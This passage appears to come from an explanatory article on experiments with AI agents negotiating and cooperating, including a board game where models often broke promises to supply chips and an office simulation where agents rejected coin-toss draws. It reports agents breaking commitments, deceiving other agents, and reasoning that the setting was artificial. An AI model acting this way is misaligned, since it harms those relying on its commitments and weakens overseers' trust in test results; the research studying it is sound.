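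Agents also break simple promises, some models far more often than others. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes a board game in which two copies of a model need each other's coloured chips to cross the board, and can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves. On average, the models failed to honour 32 per cent of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. These are older models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

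When a program enforced the promises, the pairs' combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where one player could finish without help, the weaker player gained a lot from the contracts but the stronger player gained nothing significant, so a strong agent may see little reason to sign one.

### From office tasks to powerful rivals

None of these agents could start a war. In the office, an agent that rejected the coin left a board incomplete, and a caterer that stopped delivering lost a customer. So the experiments can't show what an agent would do if accepting a loss meant giving up a province and refusing meant a destructive fight. The prospect of such a fight would make agreeing to a draw more attractive than it was in the office, but the loser would also have much more to gain by refusing the result.

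About a quarter of the agents in the 70 main runs, each with five agents, also reasoned as if the office were artificial, and most of these used one of the two DeepSeek models. Taraz and colleagues found no large difference in how often such agents deceived others, but an agent might still treat a lost draw differently if it thought nothing real was at stake.

The problem of copies choosing alike is more likely to carry over, because it comes from the models and their shared inputs, not the size of the stake. It is also the easiest problem to fix, since powerful rivals could certainly obtain a proper source of random numbers.

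A more direct test would repeat the experiment with a non-binding coin toss, using AI agents instead of students. Researchers could cheaply vary the prize, the damage from fighting and the instructions. They could also have many pairs play just one round each, to remove the influence of later draws.
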